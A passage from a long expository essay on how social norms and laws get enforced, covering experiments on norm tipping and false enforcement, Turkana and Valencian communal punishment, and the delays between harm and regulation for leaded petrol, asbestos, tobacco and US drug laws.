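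The threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of the experimental societies. When players could set the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. Across the two sets of experiments, minorities of roughly 25% to 35% could establish a new behaviour.

A campaigner can't directly apply these percentages to a real town. Andreoni and colleagues set the rewards and penalties themselves, so they knew exactly what they were. Outside the laboratory, people differ in what they want and how much they mind being taken advantage of. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) models such differences for environmental norms. In its model, the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash. Tipping is more likely when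 the new behaviour requires little sacrifice and many people dislike being better off than others, and less likely when people are mostly selfish or mainly resent being worse off.

### Enforcing a norm to look sincere

The players who set penalties too high had no private objection to enforcing them. In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) instead asked how people might come to enforce a rule that nearly all of them dislike. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story, in which the courtiers praise clothes they cannot see because they are afraid of seeming unfit for their posts.

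In one computer model, a few true believers always follow the norm and press others to do so. Everyone else privately opposes it but will give in if enough of the people around them apply pressure. Those who have given in worry that others may see them as merely going along, so some of them start criticising people who break the norm in order to appear sincere. That puts pressure on their own neighbours, who may give in and start criticising others too. Eventually, almost everyone can end up enforcing a norm that they privately oppose.

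In the model, a few believers could not spread the norm when everyone could observe everyone else, because they were too small a part of the crowd to put much pressure on anyone. They could spread it when people responded only to their immediate neighbours. One believer among a handful of neighbours can be enough to make someone give in, and the norm then spreads from there. Adding links between distant parts of the network made this less likely, since people with outside contacts could see that many others were not enforcing the norm.

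Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, found the same behaviour in the laboratory. In one experiment, participants tasted wine and came under pressure to agree with a group's mistaken verdict. Those who went along with it then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed. In a further experiment, observers took enforcement of a norm as a sign that the enforcer believed in it. Enforcing a norm therefore helps people who privately reject it appear sincere, but it also misleads everyone else about how much support the norm has.

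The number of people who enforce a norm indicates fairly well how risky it is to break, but doesn't prove that the norm is good or even popular. The collapse of a norm is also not always a loss. The Saudi husbands and the American voters both learned that fewer people around them would disapprove than they had thought. This helped women apply for jobs in Saudi Arabia and made people in the United States more willing to support an anti-immigration group in public.

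## How communities and law organise scattered enforcement

Someone who objects alone to a violation has to guess whether others agree and whether the offender will hit back. A group can remove much of this guesswork by settling in advance who judges an offence, who punishes it and how harshly. Some groups do this without police or courts.

### How the Turkana punish cowards

The Turkana are herders in northern Kenya, about a million people with no central authority of their own. Occasionally, several hundred men set out together to seize cattle from a neighbouring people. Each man runs about a 1% risk of dying, and most are not relatives or everyday companions. A man who hangs back lowers his risk and hardly changes the outcome, so each has a strong reason to free ride.

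The anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd interviewed 118 Turkana men and gathered details of 88 recent raids. *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news article on their work, reports that at least one man deserted in 43% of the raids, and that in 45% somebody fought badly enough to deserve punishment. The usual punishment was to tie the man to a tree and beat him.

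Those percentages make the Turkana sound less reliable than they are. If each of 300 men had an independent 0.2% chance of deserting, at least one would desert in about 45% of raids. However, Mathew and Boyd had no raids without the threat of punishment for comparison, so they could only infer how much the beatings contribute.

Among the Turkana, the whole community may criticise a coward, but his age-mates, a close group of men born within four to seven years of one another, are responsible for punishing him. In *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, Mathew (2017) investigated why they do so. She told Turkana adults short stories about a warrior who sees an age-mate hide during a raid. In one version, he tells his other age-mates, and together they beat the coward. In another, he does nothing. Participants then said whether the warrior who saw the coward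 had acted rightly, and whether they would criticise him, help him on the road or let him marry their daughter.

They disapproved far more of the man who did nothing, which is the kind of metanorm Axelrod's remedy requires. But they disapproved even more of a man who had a coward beaten too severely or had someone beaten on a false accusation. They also thought worse of a man for retaliating against a deserved beating than against an undeserved one.

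Whether participants judged a punishment wrong depended heavily on who carried it out. The appendix to Mathew's study reports a statistical model of these judgments for cowardice and for adultery, which a husband's clan may punish. The table shows what the model's coefficients imply for a typical participant.

| Who punishes | Chance of judging it wrong: cowardice | Chance of judging it wrong: adultery |
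|---|---|---|
| The recognised group, acting together | 3% | 1% |
| A different age group or clan | 53% | 92% |
| One man, without consulting the others | 89% | 77% |

In the stories behind the middle row, the offender's own group had refused to punish him. Even then, many participants thought outsiders had no right to step in. The Turkana are very clear about whose job it is to punish, but they have no obvious substitute if that group fails to act.

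Punishing as a group also spreads the burden. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, modelled people who first signal that they are willing to punish and then act only if enough others have signalled too. A willing punisher surrounded by defectors loses little in this model, whereas a lone enforcer in Axelrod's game loses heavily. Mathew thinks group punishment does more than share the burden, because her participants regarded a man who punished alone as a wrongdoer. In their view, agreement among age-mates made the beating legitimate.

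The evidence for the metanorm is incomplete, because Mathew heard of no real case in which anyone directly punished a man for failing to punish. She suggests that failures to punish may be rare or hard to detect, or that milder consequences are enough. Participants also risked nothing by telling a researcher that they would not let a fictional man marry their daughter. They believed that a coward would be more likely to help a warrior who had spared him, so a man has something to gain by keeping quiet.

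Laboratory evidence on the same question varies by country. Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, let uninvolved observers pay to punish players who had exploited a cooperative partner. In the United Kingdom, each observer punished less when other observers were present, although total punishment was higher. When observers could also punish one another, they heavily punished those who had failed to punish an offender. The combined threat then made cooperating with a cooperative partner a player's best choice. In India, observers punished less overall, and exploiting a partner was still profitable.

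### Small fines and many watchers

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for centuries without ruining them. In most of her cases, the users watched and punished one another or hired guards who answered to them. *Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes in detail one of the best-documented cases, the irrigated farmland around Valencia in Spain.

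When water is short, as it usually is, the farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order. Each may use as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none, so nobody knows exactly when his turn will come. A farmer who isn't ready at his gate has to wait for the next round, so he works near the canal as his turn approaches. From there he can see whether the man ahead is taking too long, and that man can see whether the next farmer opens his gate early. Since both are already at the canal, monitoring takes little extra effort.

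Guards patrol the canals as well. They work for the syndic, an elected official who must farm land on the same canal as the farmers who elect him. Anyone with a complaint can take it to the water court, which meets on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral. The syndics of the other canals question those involved and decide on the spot, without lawyers and in front of a crowd.

Books of fines survive for Castellón, a nearby town with a similar system, and record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others were careless acts such as flooding a road. Two thirds of the people fined in a given year appear only once.

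Ostrom used these records to estimate how often farmers obeyed the rules. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If water came round every two weeks, each had about 25 chances a year to steal it, or 25,000 chances in all. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or one for every 125 chances. Even if guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers obeyed the rules about 97% of the time.

Yet the officials usually fined farmers only a few pennies, though the rules allowed heavy fines. They took account of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. A calculation like Kleiman's for parking would predict widespread theft, because in a dry spell stolen water could be worth far more than the fine.

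Ostrom's explanation is that most farmers were willing to obey as long as their neighbours did. They needed reassurance that others weren't taking advantage of them, and they got it from seeing guards catch people. About a third of the irrigators met a guard over an offence in a given year, so everyone knew the guards were working. If an otherwise honest farmer stole once to save his crop, a small fine was enough to remind him of his obligations, while a large one might have made him hostile. Repeated theft threatened everyone's confidence more, and Ostrom expected penalties to rise with it.

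The Japanese villages in her book used the whole scale of penalties. Mounted "detectives" patrolled the common mountain land and could settle a minor offence by demanding some cash and sake for themselves. The village could also confiscate the offender's harvest, tools and horse, and charge a fine for the return of the tools and horse. For the worst offences, it could shun or banish people.

The scale of penalties also left room for judgement. One detective found thirty people, including the heads of leading families, cutting poles on closed land. They believed the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetables. The village had them donate to its school, because with so many respected people involved, a heavy penalty might have split the village, and a pardon would have made the closure meaningless.

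In both places, enforcers gained from catching offenders. Guards in the Spanish systems kept part of the fines, and the Japanese detectives kept the sake. This gives enforcers a reason to act, and possibly to invent offences, so it matters that the farmers could dismiss their guards. Guala (2010), in an earlier version of his objection to the punishment experiments, cites such institutions as evidence that lasting cooperation relies on sanctions that burden the punisher little.

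Ostrom called her list of conditions for success speculative and did not claim any of them was necessary. The users in these cases were also unusually well placed to enforce rules, because they were a known set of people who expected to remain neighbours for life, and anyone could see a flooded field.

### Paying for punishment in advance

The Turkana organise punishment but have no budget for it. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* treats such arrangements as a halfway stage between informal punishment by outsiders and a modern legal system, in which people also pool resources to pay for enforcement. Theorists call this pool punishment. Members pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will misbehave, and the fund pays to punish anyone who does.

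The main advantage of a fund is that anyone can see who hasn't paid, even if there hasn't been an offence for years. When members punish each other directly, as in Axelrod's games, those who would never punish can spread unnoticed while offences are rare.

The disadvantage of a fund is its expense. In the four-player public goods game, free riding gains a player 12 tokens. Suppose the group wants to take 15 tokens from any free rider. If 1 token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, peers spend 5 tokens per offence. A fund that charges each player 1 token per round collects 40 tokens over ten rounds, whether or not anyone free rides. Over the same ten rounds, peers spend 5 tokens if someone free rides once and nothing if nobody does.

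Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared peer punishment with pool punishment, in which members pay into a fund that punishes offenders. In their model, where people copy whoever is doing well, peer punishment was more efficient but pool punishment was more stable. The population settled on a fund only if it also penalised members who contributed to the joint project but not to the punishment. Without that penalty, these members undercut the fund, and peer punishment did better. A later laboratory test also found that funds emerge only with this second penalty, although peer punishment was more stable than the theory had predicted. Governments apply this kind of penalty when they prosecute people who don't pay the taxes that support the police.

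In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under sanctions, using 84 students in groups of 12. Before each of 30 rounds, every student chose between two communities playing a public goods game. Only one community let members punish or reward each other, which they paid for individually rather than through a common fund. About a third of the students chose that community in the first round, but more than 90% were in it by the last. Contributions there were close to the maximum, while those in the other community fell to almost nothing.

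*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The result held fully in five laboratories and was weaker in the other two, though it still favoured sanctions. People evidently dislike the idea of sanctions more than living with them. But the students could compare both communities every round and move between them for free, and few people can try out another country's laws this way.

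### Law as a signal to private enforcers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that law can work even if the authorities punish nobody. In *What Is Law?* (2012), they model a seller who deals repeatedly with two buyers and may cheat either of them. Only a boycott by both buyers is enough to deter the seller. But each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating. If one complains about late delivery, the other may think a few days' delay is normal and keep trading.

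Now suppose that an authority both buyers recognise announces publicly which acts are wrongful. Each buyer can then expect the other to join a boycott over those acts and no others. A buyer who has not been cheated gives up some trade by joining, but helps preserve an arrangement that will protect him if he is cheated later. This only works if each buyer finds the public rules close enough to his own idea of fairness, because a buyer whose complaints the authority always rejects gains nothing from supporting other people's boycotts.

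Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why it matters that legal rules are public, clear, stable and general. People can't coordinate on a secret or constantly changing list of offences. One of their historical examples is medieval Iceland, which had courts and an official who recited the law from memory, but no police or executive. The winner of a case had to enforce the judgment himself. If the loser became an outlaw, nobody was supposed to shelter him and anyone could kill him. Such cases show that law can operate without state enforcement, but not how often it succeeds. Iceland's system ended in civil war and submission to the Norwegian king.

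Coordination also affects what kind of rule people can enforce. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) begin *Why norms are categorical* by asking why governments have a norm against chemical weapons, regardless of the number of victims, but no comparable norm against killing more than, say, 1% of a country's civilians, even though the deaths are presumably what matters.

Suppose two governments each want to impose sanctions only if the other does. In Hoffman and colleagues' example, a government gets 4 if both impose sanctions or if neither does, 0 if it imposes them alone, and 2 if only the other imposes them. If q is the probability that the other government will impose sanctions, imposing them has an expected payoff of 4q and staying out has an expected payoff of 2q + 4(1 − q). Imposing sanctions is therefore better only when q is more than two thirds.

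Under the 1% rule, each government makes its own imperfect estimate of the deaths. A government whose estimate is exactly 1% has to assume that the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. That makes q one half, so it doesn't impose sanctions. The other government can work this out and will hesitate at estimates slightly above 1%, which makes the first hesitate at slightly higher estimates still. In simulations, the threshold kept drifting until everyone always imposed sanctions or nobody ever did.

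A rule against chemical weapons avoids this because inspectors either find residue or don't. Suppose these weapons are used in 20% of conflicts and each government's test is wrong 5% of the time. A government that tests positive can be 79% sure that the other government's test is positive too, which is above two thirds. If it tests negative, that chance is only about 6%. Neither result leaves a government near the point of indifference, so the drift doesn't start.

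A category can be clear and still be unjust. Hoffman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the segregated American South, where the "one drop" rule divided people by ancestry rather than shade of skin. Like the ban on chemical weapons, the rule was easy for people to enforce together because it drew a clear line.

Their result applies to enforcers who decide separately and want to act only if others do. A speed limit works even though it is a threshold on a continuous scale, because a police officer with a radar gun can enforce it alone. A court can also make a vague standard enforceable. If judges announce that a particular delay was unreasonable, everyone hears the same verdict, and the private doubts that would have undermined a boycott no longer matter. The authority Hadfield and Weingast describe can therefore also use public rulings to turn a question of degree into a yes or no.

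### Why the state still needs ordinary enforcers

In a modern state, people can leave arrests, trials and prisons to specialists. Their own willingness to act still matters, because the specialists have to know about an offence before they can act, and they mostly depend on somebody telling them.

Often nobody reports a crime to the police. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics asks a large sample of households every year about crimes against them, including those the police never heard about. In its survey for 2023, people had reported about 45% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes to the police. About seven in ten property crimes would therefore have gone unpunished even if the police had solved every one reported to them. In the bureau's earlier analysis of unreported violent crimes from 2006 to 2010, about a third of victims had not gone to the police because they dealt with the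 matter another way, such as privately or through an official like a school principal, and 13% because they feared reprisals or did not want to get the offender into trouble.

Low reporting does not always mean that offenders face no consequences, but it limits what police and courts can do. Cameras and tax records reveal some offences without a witness. For a theft or an assault, though, the state still relies on people to volunteer a report, even though it has taken over the rest of enforcement. Reporting is less risky than confronting an offender, but it is still a burden that people can leave to others.

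The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson modelled this dependence on private reports in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). In the model, people choose how to behave and then deal with a random partner, who may report them if they are breaking the law. Law-abiding partners have a reason to report because the other person's conduct harms them, but partners who are breaking the law themselves keep quiet. When a law forbids what most people do, most potential witnesses are therefore offenders too, and hardly anyone reports violations.

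Suppose, for example, that 100 people deal with one another in pairs, and half of them currently do something that a new law will forbid. A violator loses 150 if reported, and only law-abiding partners report. With V violators, each violator's expected loss is 150(1 − V/100), or 150 − 1.5V.

People's gains from breaking a mild law would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. With V violators, the number of people who gain more than they expect to lose is 100 − (150 − 1.5V), or 1.5V − 50. Starting from 50, the number of violators falls to 25 and then to zero.

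A stricter law that adds 30 to everyone's gain from breaking it changes the formula to 1.5V − 20. Starting from 50, the number of violators rises to 55, 63, 74, 91 and finally 100. Yet everyone would obey the strict law if the authorities passed the mild one first and tightened it once everybody complied. A lone violator would then be sure to lose 150 and could gain at most 130.

Acemoglu and Jackson reach the same conclusion in their fuller model, in which people also prefer to behave as their partners do. Laws that conflict strongly with prevailing norms may backfire, and gradual tightening can succeed where a sudden ban fails. In their model, self-interest determines whether people report violations. The surveys suggest that people also stay silent out of fear or because they have settled the matter themselves, so violations can go unreported even when nearly everyone agrees with the law.

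The state may also weaken the informal enforcement it relies on. Robert Ellickson, who studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes among themselves, warned that lawmakers who ignore the conditions for informal cooperation may create "both more law and less order". An essay in the magazine Comment applies this warning to American cities, arguing that heavy reliance on police and prisons disrupts the relationships through which neighbours keep order. Mathew similarly suggests that metanorms like those of the Turkana may decay once a state takes over punishment, which would explain why students in laboratory experiments so often punish the wrong people.

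In Herrmann and colleagues' comparison of 16 cities, by contrast, students punished contributors less where the rule of law was stronger. But all of those cities were already under state rule, so the comparison can't show what happens when a people like the Turkana first comes under it.

Even willing witnesses need a rule to appeal to. A guest who phoned the fire department about a locked exit could expect an inspector to know what to do. If she had phoned about the new foam on the ceiling, the inspector might have shared her worry but could not have ordered its removal until someone made a rule about it.

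## Where the time goes between a harm and a rule

Before an inspector can order foam removed from a ceiling, the foam usually has to hurt someone, somebody has to notice the injury, and investigators have to trace it to the foam. Politicians then have to take an interest, agree on a rule and pay people to enforce it. Any of these stages can take weeks or decades, and the causes of delay differ by stage.

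The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects histories of long delays. One chapter, Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, covers leaded petrol from the first warnings to its withdrawal in the United States and Europe. Herbert Needleman helped establish the harm, and the industry attacked him for it, so he was not a neutral historian, but the main dates are not in dispute. Leaded petrol was on sale somewhere in the world from 1923 until 2021.

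### Noticing the harm

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped petrol from igniting too early in the engine. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who led the service, asked the company about the risk. Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, though he admitted nobody had collected experimental data.

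In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and others hallucinated. At least six more died at two other plants. Newspapers ran pictures of workers being taken away in straitjackets, and New York State banned leaded gasoline.

The harm to the public was much harder to see. Needleman's 1979 study of children's milk teeth linked higher lead levels to an average IQ about 5 points lower. If scores follow the usual bell curve, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering the average by 5 points raises the share of children scoring below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8%. Among 100,000 children, that is about 2,500 more with serious difficulties. But no parent could have known that their child would otherwise have scored 5 points higher.

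Asbestos causes diseases that anyone can see, but they take decades to appear. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, another chapter in the agency's series, put the average delay after first exposure at about 40 years for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and 20 to 25 years for lung cancer. The delay also makes it hard to judge safety measures, a problem they call the "latency lacuna". In 1955, few workers had spent 20 years in factories with improved dust control, so researchers could not tell whether the improvements had worked. By the time they could, factories had changed again, and manufacturers could once more blame the deaths on earlier conditions.

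Sometimes a witness reports a harm early and nobody investigates. In 1899, a 33-year-old asbestos worker told a London doctor, Montague Murray, that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray mentioned the case to a government inquiry in 1906. Nobody checked the man's claim, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

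### Tracing it to a cause

In May 1925, the Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol. The manufacturers argued that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and several doctors replied that the manufacturers should first show that the fuel was safe. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed the harm.

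The manufacturers suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months, the committee studied 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged the government to keep studying the question, but the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, the companies that made the additive paid for all the research on it.

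Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. Critics pointed out that the other workers had been exposed too. Kehoe then found lead in farmers outside Mexico City as well, which seemed to settle the dispute.

Comparing workers exposed to lead with people who have also absorbed it understates the harm. Suppose each unit of lead does one unit of damage, and the workers have absorbed ten units and the comparison group eight. The comparison shows only two units of damage, although the workers have suffered ten. As lead spreads, it becomes harder to find unexposed people for comparison.

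Clair Patterson, the geochemist who worked out the age of the Earth, found the error because lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he published evidence that people's bodies contained hundreds of times as much lead as those of their pre-industrial ancestors. According to Needleman and Gee, he turned down research money from the manufacturers, and then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Kehoe's conclusion had stood for some 30 years before Patterson, a scientist from another field, successfully challenged it.

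The companies could keep selling leaded fuel as long as its harm was in doubt, without having to prove that lead was safe. Cigarette companies also understood the value of doubt. In 1969, an executive at the American firm Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product".

Some doubt about what caused a harm is genuine. In one study, asbestos alone multiplied a worker's risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10, but the two together multiplied it by more than 50. When a worker who smoked got lung cancer, no doctor could attribute it to one cause. The Independent reports that doctors described lung cancers caused by asbestos in the mid-1930s, but that experts did not consider the link proved until 1955. That year Richard Doll published a study of workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale, which the company's directors had tried to suppress.

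### Getting political attention

Leaded petrol did not go through the stages in order. It drew attention from politicians and newspapers in 1924 and 1925, before anyone could measure its effect on the public, and then lost that attention for about 40 years. After the committee's report, the manufacturers accepted a voluntary limit on the amount of lead, which removed any pressure on the government to regulate. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competing companies to stop criticising the fuel's safety. Apparently, a warning that comes too early can use up public attention before there is evidence to justify it.

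Leaded petrol came under scrutiny again in 1966, when Senator Edward Muskie held hearings on air pollution and Patterson criticised health officials for relying on the industry's data. The biggest help came when General Motors, a powerful company, changed sides. It had sold its stake in the additive in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to comply with a new clean air law. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed drivers to stop using it.

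Luck also helped in Europe. A British campaign called CLEAR, with a millionaire's support, publicised the danger of lead to children. In 1983, with an election approaching, the government accepted a recommendation for lead-free petrol within half an hour of its publication. Germany wanted catalytic converters because pollution was killing its forests. The environmental policy expert Nigel Haigh thinks the European law of 1985 might not have passed, or not so soon, if either concern had been missing.

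Exhaust fumes harmed millions of people slightly, while a ban threatened a few companies with large losses. Each parent could therefore leave the campaigning to others, just as each guest in the dance hall could let someone else mention the locked exit. One rich supporter took on much of that burden, like the volunteers in the stealing experiments who had little to lose by acting.

A single recognisable victim can also attract attention that statistics do not. In 1982, British television showed a documentary about Alice Jefferson, who was 47 and had mesothelioma after only a few months' work at an asbestos factory. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional, but the government responded by carrying out recommendations an official inquiry had made in 1979.

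### Making a rule and defending it in court

In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to reduce lead in petrol in stages. During an oil shortage that winter, a newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The EPA estimated 30,000. Manufacturers sued, and a court set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". A further ruling restored it in 1976, and the manufacturers then lost at the Supreme Court.

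Litigation delayed an American asbestos ban for much longer. The EPA banned most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1991, and the agency did not ban the remaining uses of white asbestos until 2024. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* notes that the 2024 announcement may have surprised people who remembered crews removing asbestos from schools in the 1970s and assumed it was already illegal.

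Chemical companies then challenged the new ban as too strict, while a union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On November 19, 2026, the same appeals court dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* that none of the challengers had standing, the legal right to sue. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the court never considered whether the ban was justified. Two months earlier, the court had thrown out another EPA rule from 2024. Jones (2026) reports in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that this rule had prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of the solvent methylene chloride.

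Although lawsuits against a rule tend to delay it, lawsuits against a manufacturer can speed up regulation. The economist Viscusi (2024) argues that US regulators were lax about asbestos until a wave of claims by its victims spurred them to impose strict standards.

A government can also avoid a fight by making a rule that changes little. In 1982, Britain decided that officials should act when a person's blood lead reached 25 micrograms per decilitre. A survey had already shown that the vast majority of people were below that level.

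### Enforcing it

The American rule on petrol worked well once it took effect. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. But older cars still ran on leaded fuel, and the United States did not finish phasing it out until 1995. The average child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000.

Leaded petrol was on sale for 98 years, almost half of them after the American rule of 1973, when governments elsewhere no longer had to discover the danger for themselves. Many poorer countries were still selling it when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it in 2002. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016, and UNEP announced in August 2021 that Algeria had become the last country to stop. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021)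 gives UNEP's estimate that ending its use prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

Britain introduced its first asbestos rules quickly but hardly enforced them. A government study published in 1930 found that 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The first regulations followed in 1931, but Gee and Greenberg report that officials brought only two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people such as insulation workers, who often faced greater risks.

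### Asbestos and tobacco compared

The table divides the British responses to asbestos and tobacco into stages.

| Stage | Asbestos in Britain | Tobacco in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| From large-scale use to noticing harm | 1880–1898 (18 years) | 1880s–1947 (about 60 years) |
| From noticing harm to establishing the cause | 1898–1930 (32 years) | 1947–1950 (3 years) |
| From cause to political attention | 1930 (less than a year) | 1950–1962 (12 years) |
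| From attention to a first rule | 1930–1931 (1 year) | 1962–1965 (3 years) |
| From first rule to a much stricter one | 1931–1969 (38 years) | 1965–2007 (42 years) |

The asbestos timeline begins with the opening of the Rochdale factory and a report by the factory inspector Lucy Deane, who described the injuries the dust caused. In 1930, asbestos was established as the cause of asbestosis, but not of cancer. The 1969 rules still took no account of cancer, and Britain did not ban white asbestos until 1999.

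For tobacco, the dates mark the arrival of machine-made cigarettes, an expert meeting on the rise in lung cancer, and the study in which Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked that rise to smoking. The later dates mark a Royal College of Physicians report, a ban on television advertising of cigarettes, and England's ban on smoking in enclosed workplaces and public places.

The delays for tobacco and asbestos clearly fell at different stages, though other historians might choose different dates. Once researchers looked into the rise in lung cancer, they needed only three years to identify smoking as the cause, but politicians took much longer to respond. The first asbestos rule followed within a year of the government's study, but weak enforcement undid much of the benefit of acting early. More research would have done little to speed up action on tobacco after 1950, and more inspectors would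 have helped asbestos workers far more after 1931 than before.

Even a perfect rule would not have prevented many of the deaths from earlier asbestos exposure. Gee and Greenberg report that researchers expected mesothelioma deaths in Britain to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

### Two American drug laws that passed within months

In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for sore throats and other infections. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that companies did not then need government approval to sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only against false claims about ingredients, and it seized the medicine on the technicality that an "elixir" should contain alcohol.

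President Franklin Roosevelt signed a new Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, less than a year after the first deaths. The victims had all taken one named product and died soon afterwards, so doctors could identify the cause quickly. Congress also already had a bill. *Part II* of the FDA's official history describes how the agency had sought a stronger law since the early 1930s, with help from journalists and consumer groups. Senators held hearings on a bill in December 1933, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups over it. The deaths ended that struggle and led Congress to require manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

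The next major drug law followed a similar course. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of women in Europe and elsewhere took the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy and gave birth to babies with severe defects. Few Americans took it, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval. American newspapers began covering the story in July 1962, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

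Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices. The best-known part of the new law required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe. So the disaster helped pass a reform that politicians had partly designed for another purpose.

In both cases, the harm was visible and fairly easy to trace to the drug. The elixir killed its victims quickly, and thalidomide caused unusual malformations that doctors could see at birth. Parents had no such sign that lead was affecting their children.

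But dramatic deaths with a clear cause are not enough by themselves to produce a rule. The petrol workers of 1924 also died suddenly, and everyone knew which chemical had killed them. Manufacturers could still blame the deaths on careless factory workers rather than on the fuel in people's cars. And unlike the campaigners of 1937, the fuel's critics had not already spent years negotiating a national bill.

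### Do disasters produce laws?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland examines the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds both successes and failures. As with the election results discussed earlier, everyone learns of a focusing event at once and knows that others have too. A slow poison such as lead rarely causes such an event.

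In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 drug law, Carpenter and Sin (2007) remark that scholars often claim new regulation follows crises or scandals. Few had tested the claim. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, Kahn (2007) tested it for the US House of Representatives using five events: the pollution at Love Canal in New York, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak in Bhopal, India, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska.

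Kahn compared how the same members voted on 15 measures connected with these events and on other environmental measures in the same year. On average, they were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the measures connected with the events. They were 15 points more likely to take that side after Love Canal, but 27 points less likely after Chernobyl.

Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists proposed more ambitious laws after a disaster. Sponsors of the disaster-related measures had voted pro-environment about 73% of the time, compared with 57% for other sponsors. Among the votes where Kahn knew the sponsor, the gap nearly disappeared once he accounted for the sponsor's voting record.

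One comparison is harder to explain this way. In 1975, before both nuclear accidents, the House voted on whether to lift or raise the limits on compensation for such accidents. It voted on this again in 1987, after both had happened. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting the change to opposing it, and only 5 switched the other way.

These results show that disasters do not reliably change politicians' minds, but a disaster can still bring a stalled bill to a vote even if few minds change. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability since 1975. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil in March 1989, the House passed a bill by 375 votes to 5.

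The opportunity for reform after a disaster may be short. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in the two-year Congress that began in 1979, but only three times in the one that began in 1987. *New York Times* coverage of the disasters had stopped after about three years. Yet the historian Balleisen (2014) observes in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because the causes and remedies are complicated. Reformers who have to start drafting after a disaster may well find that the public has lost interest before they finish.

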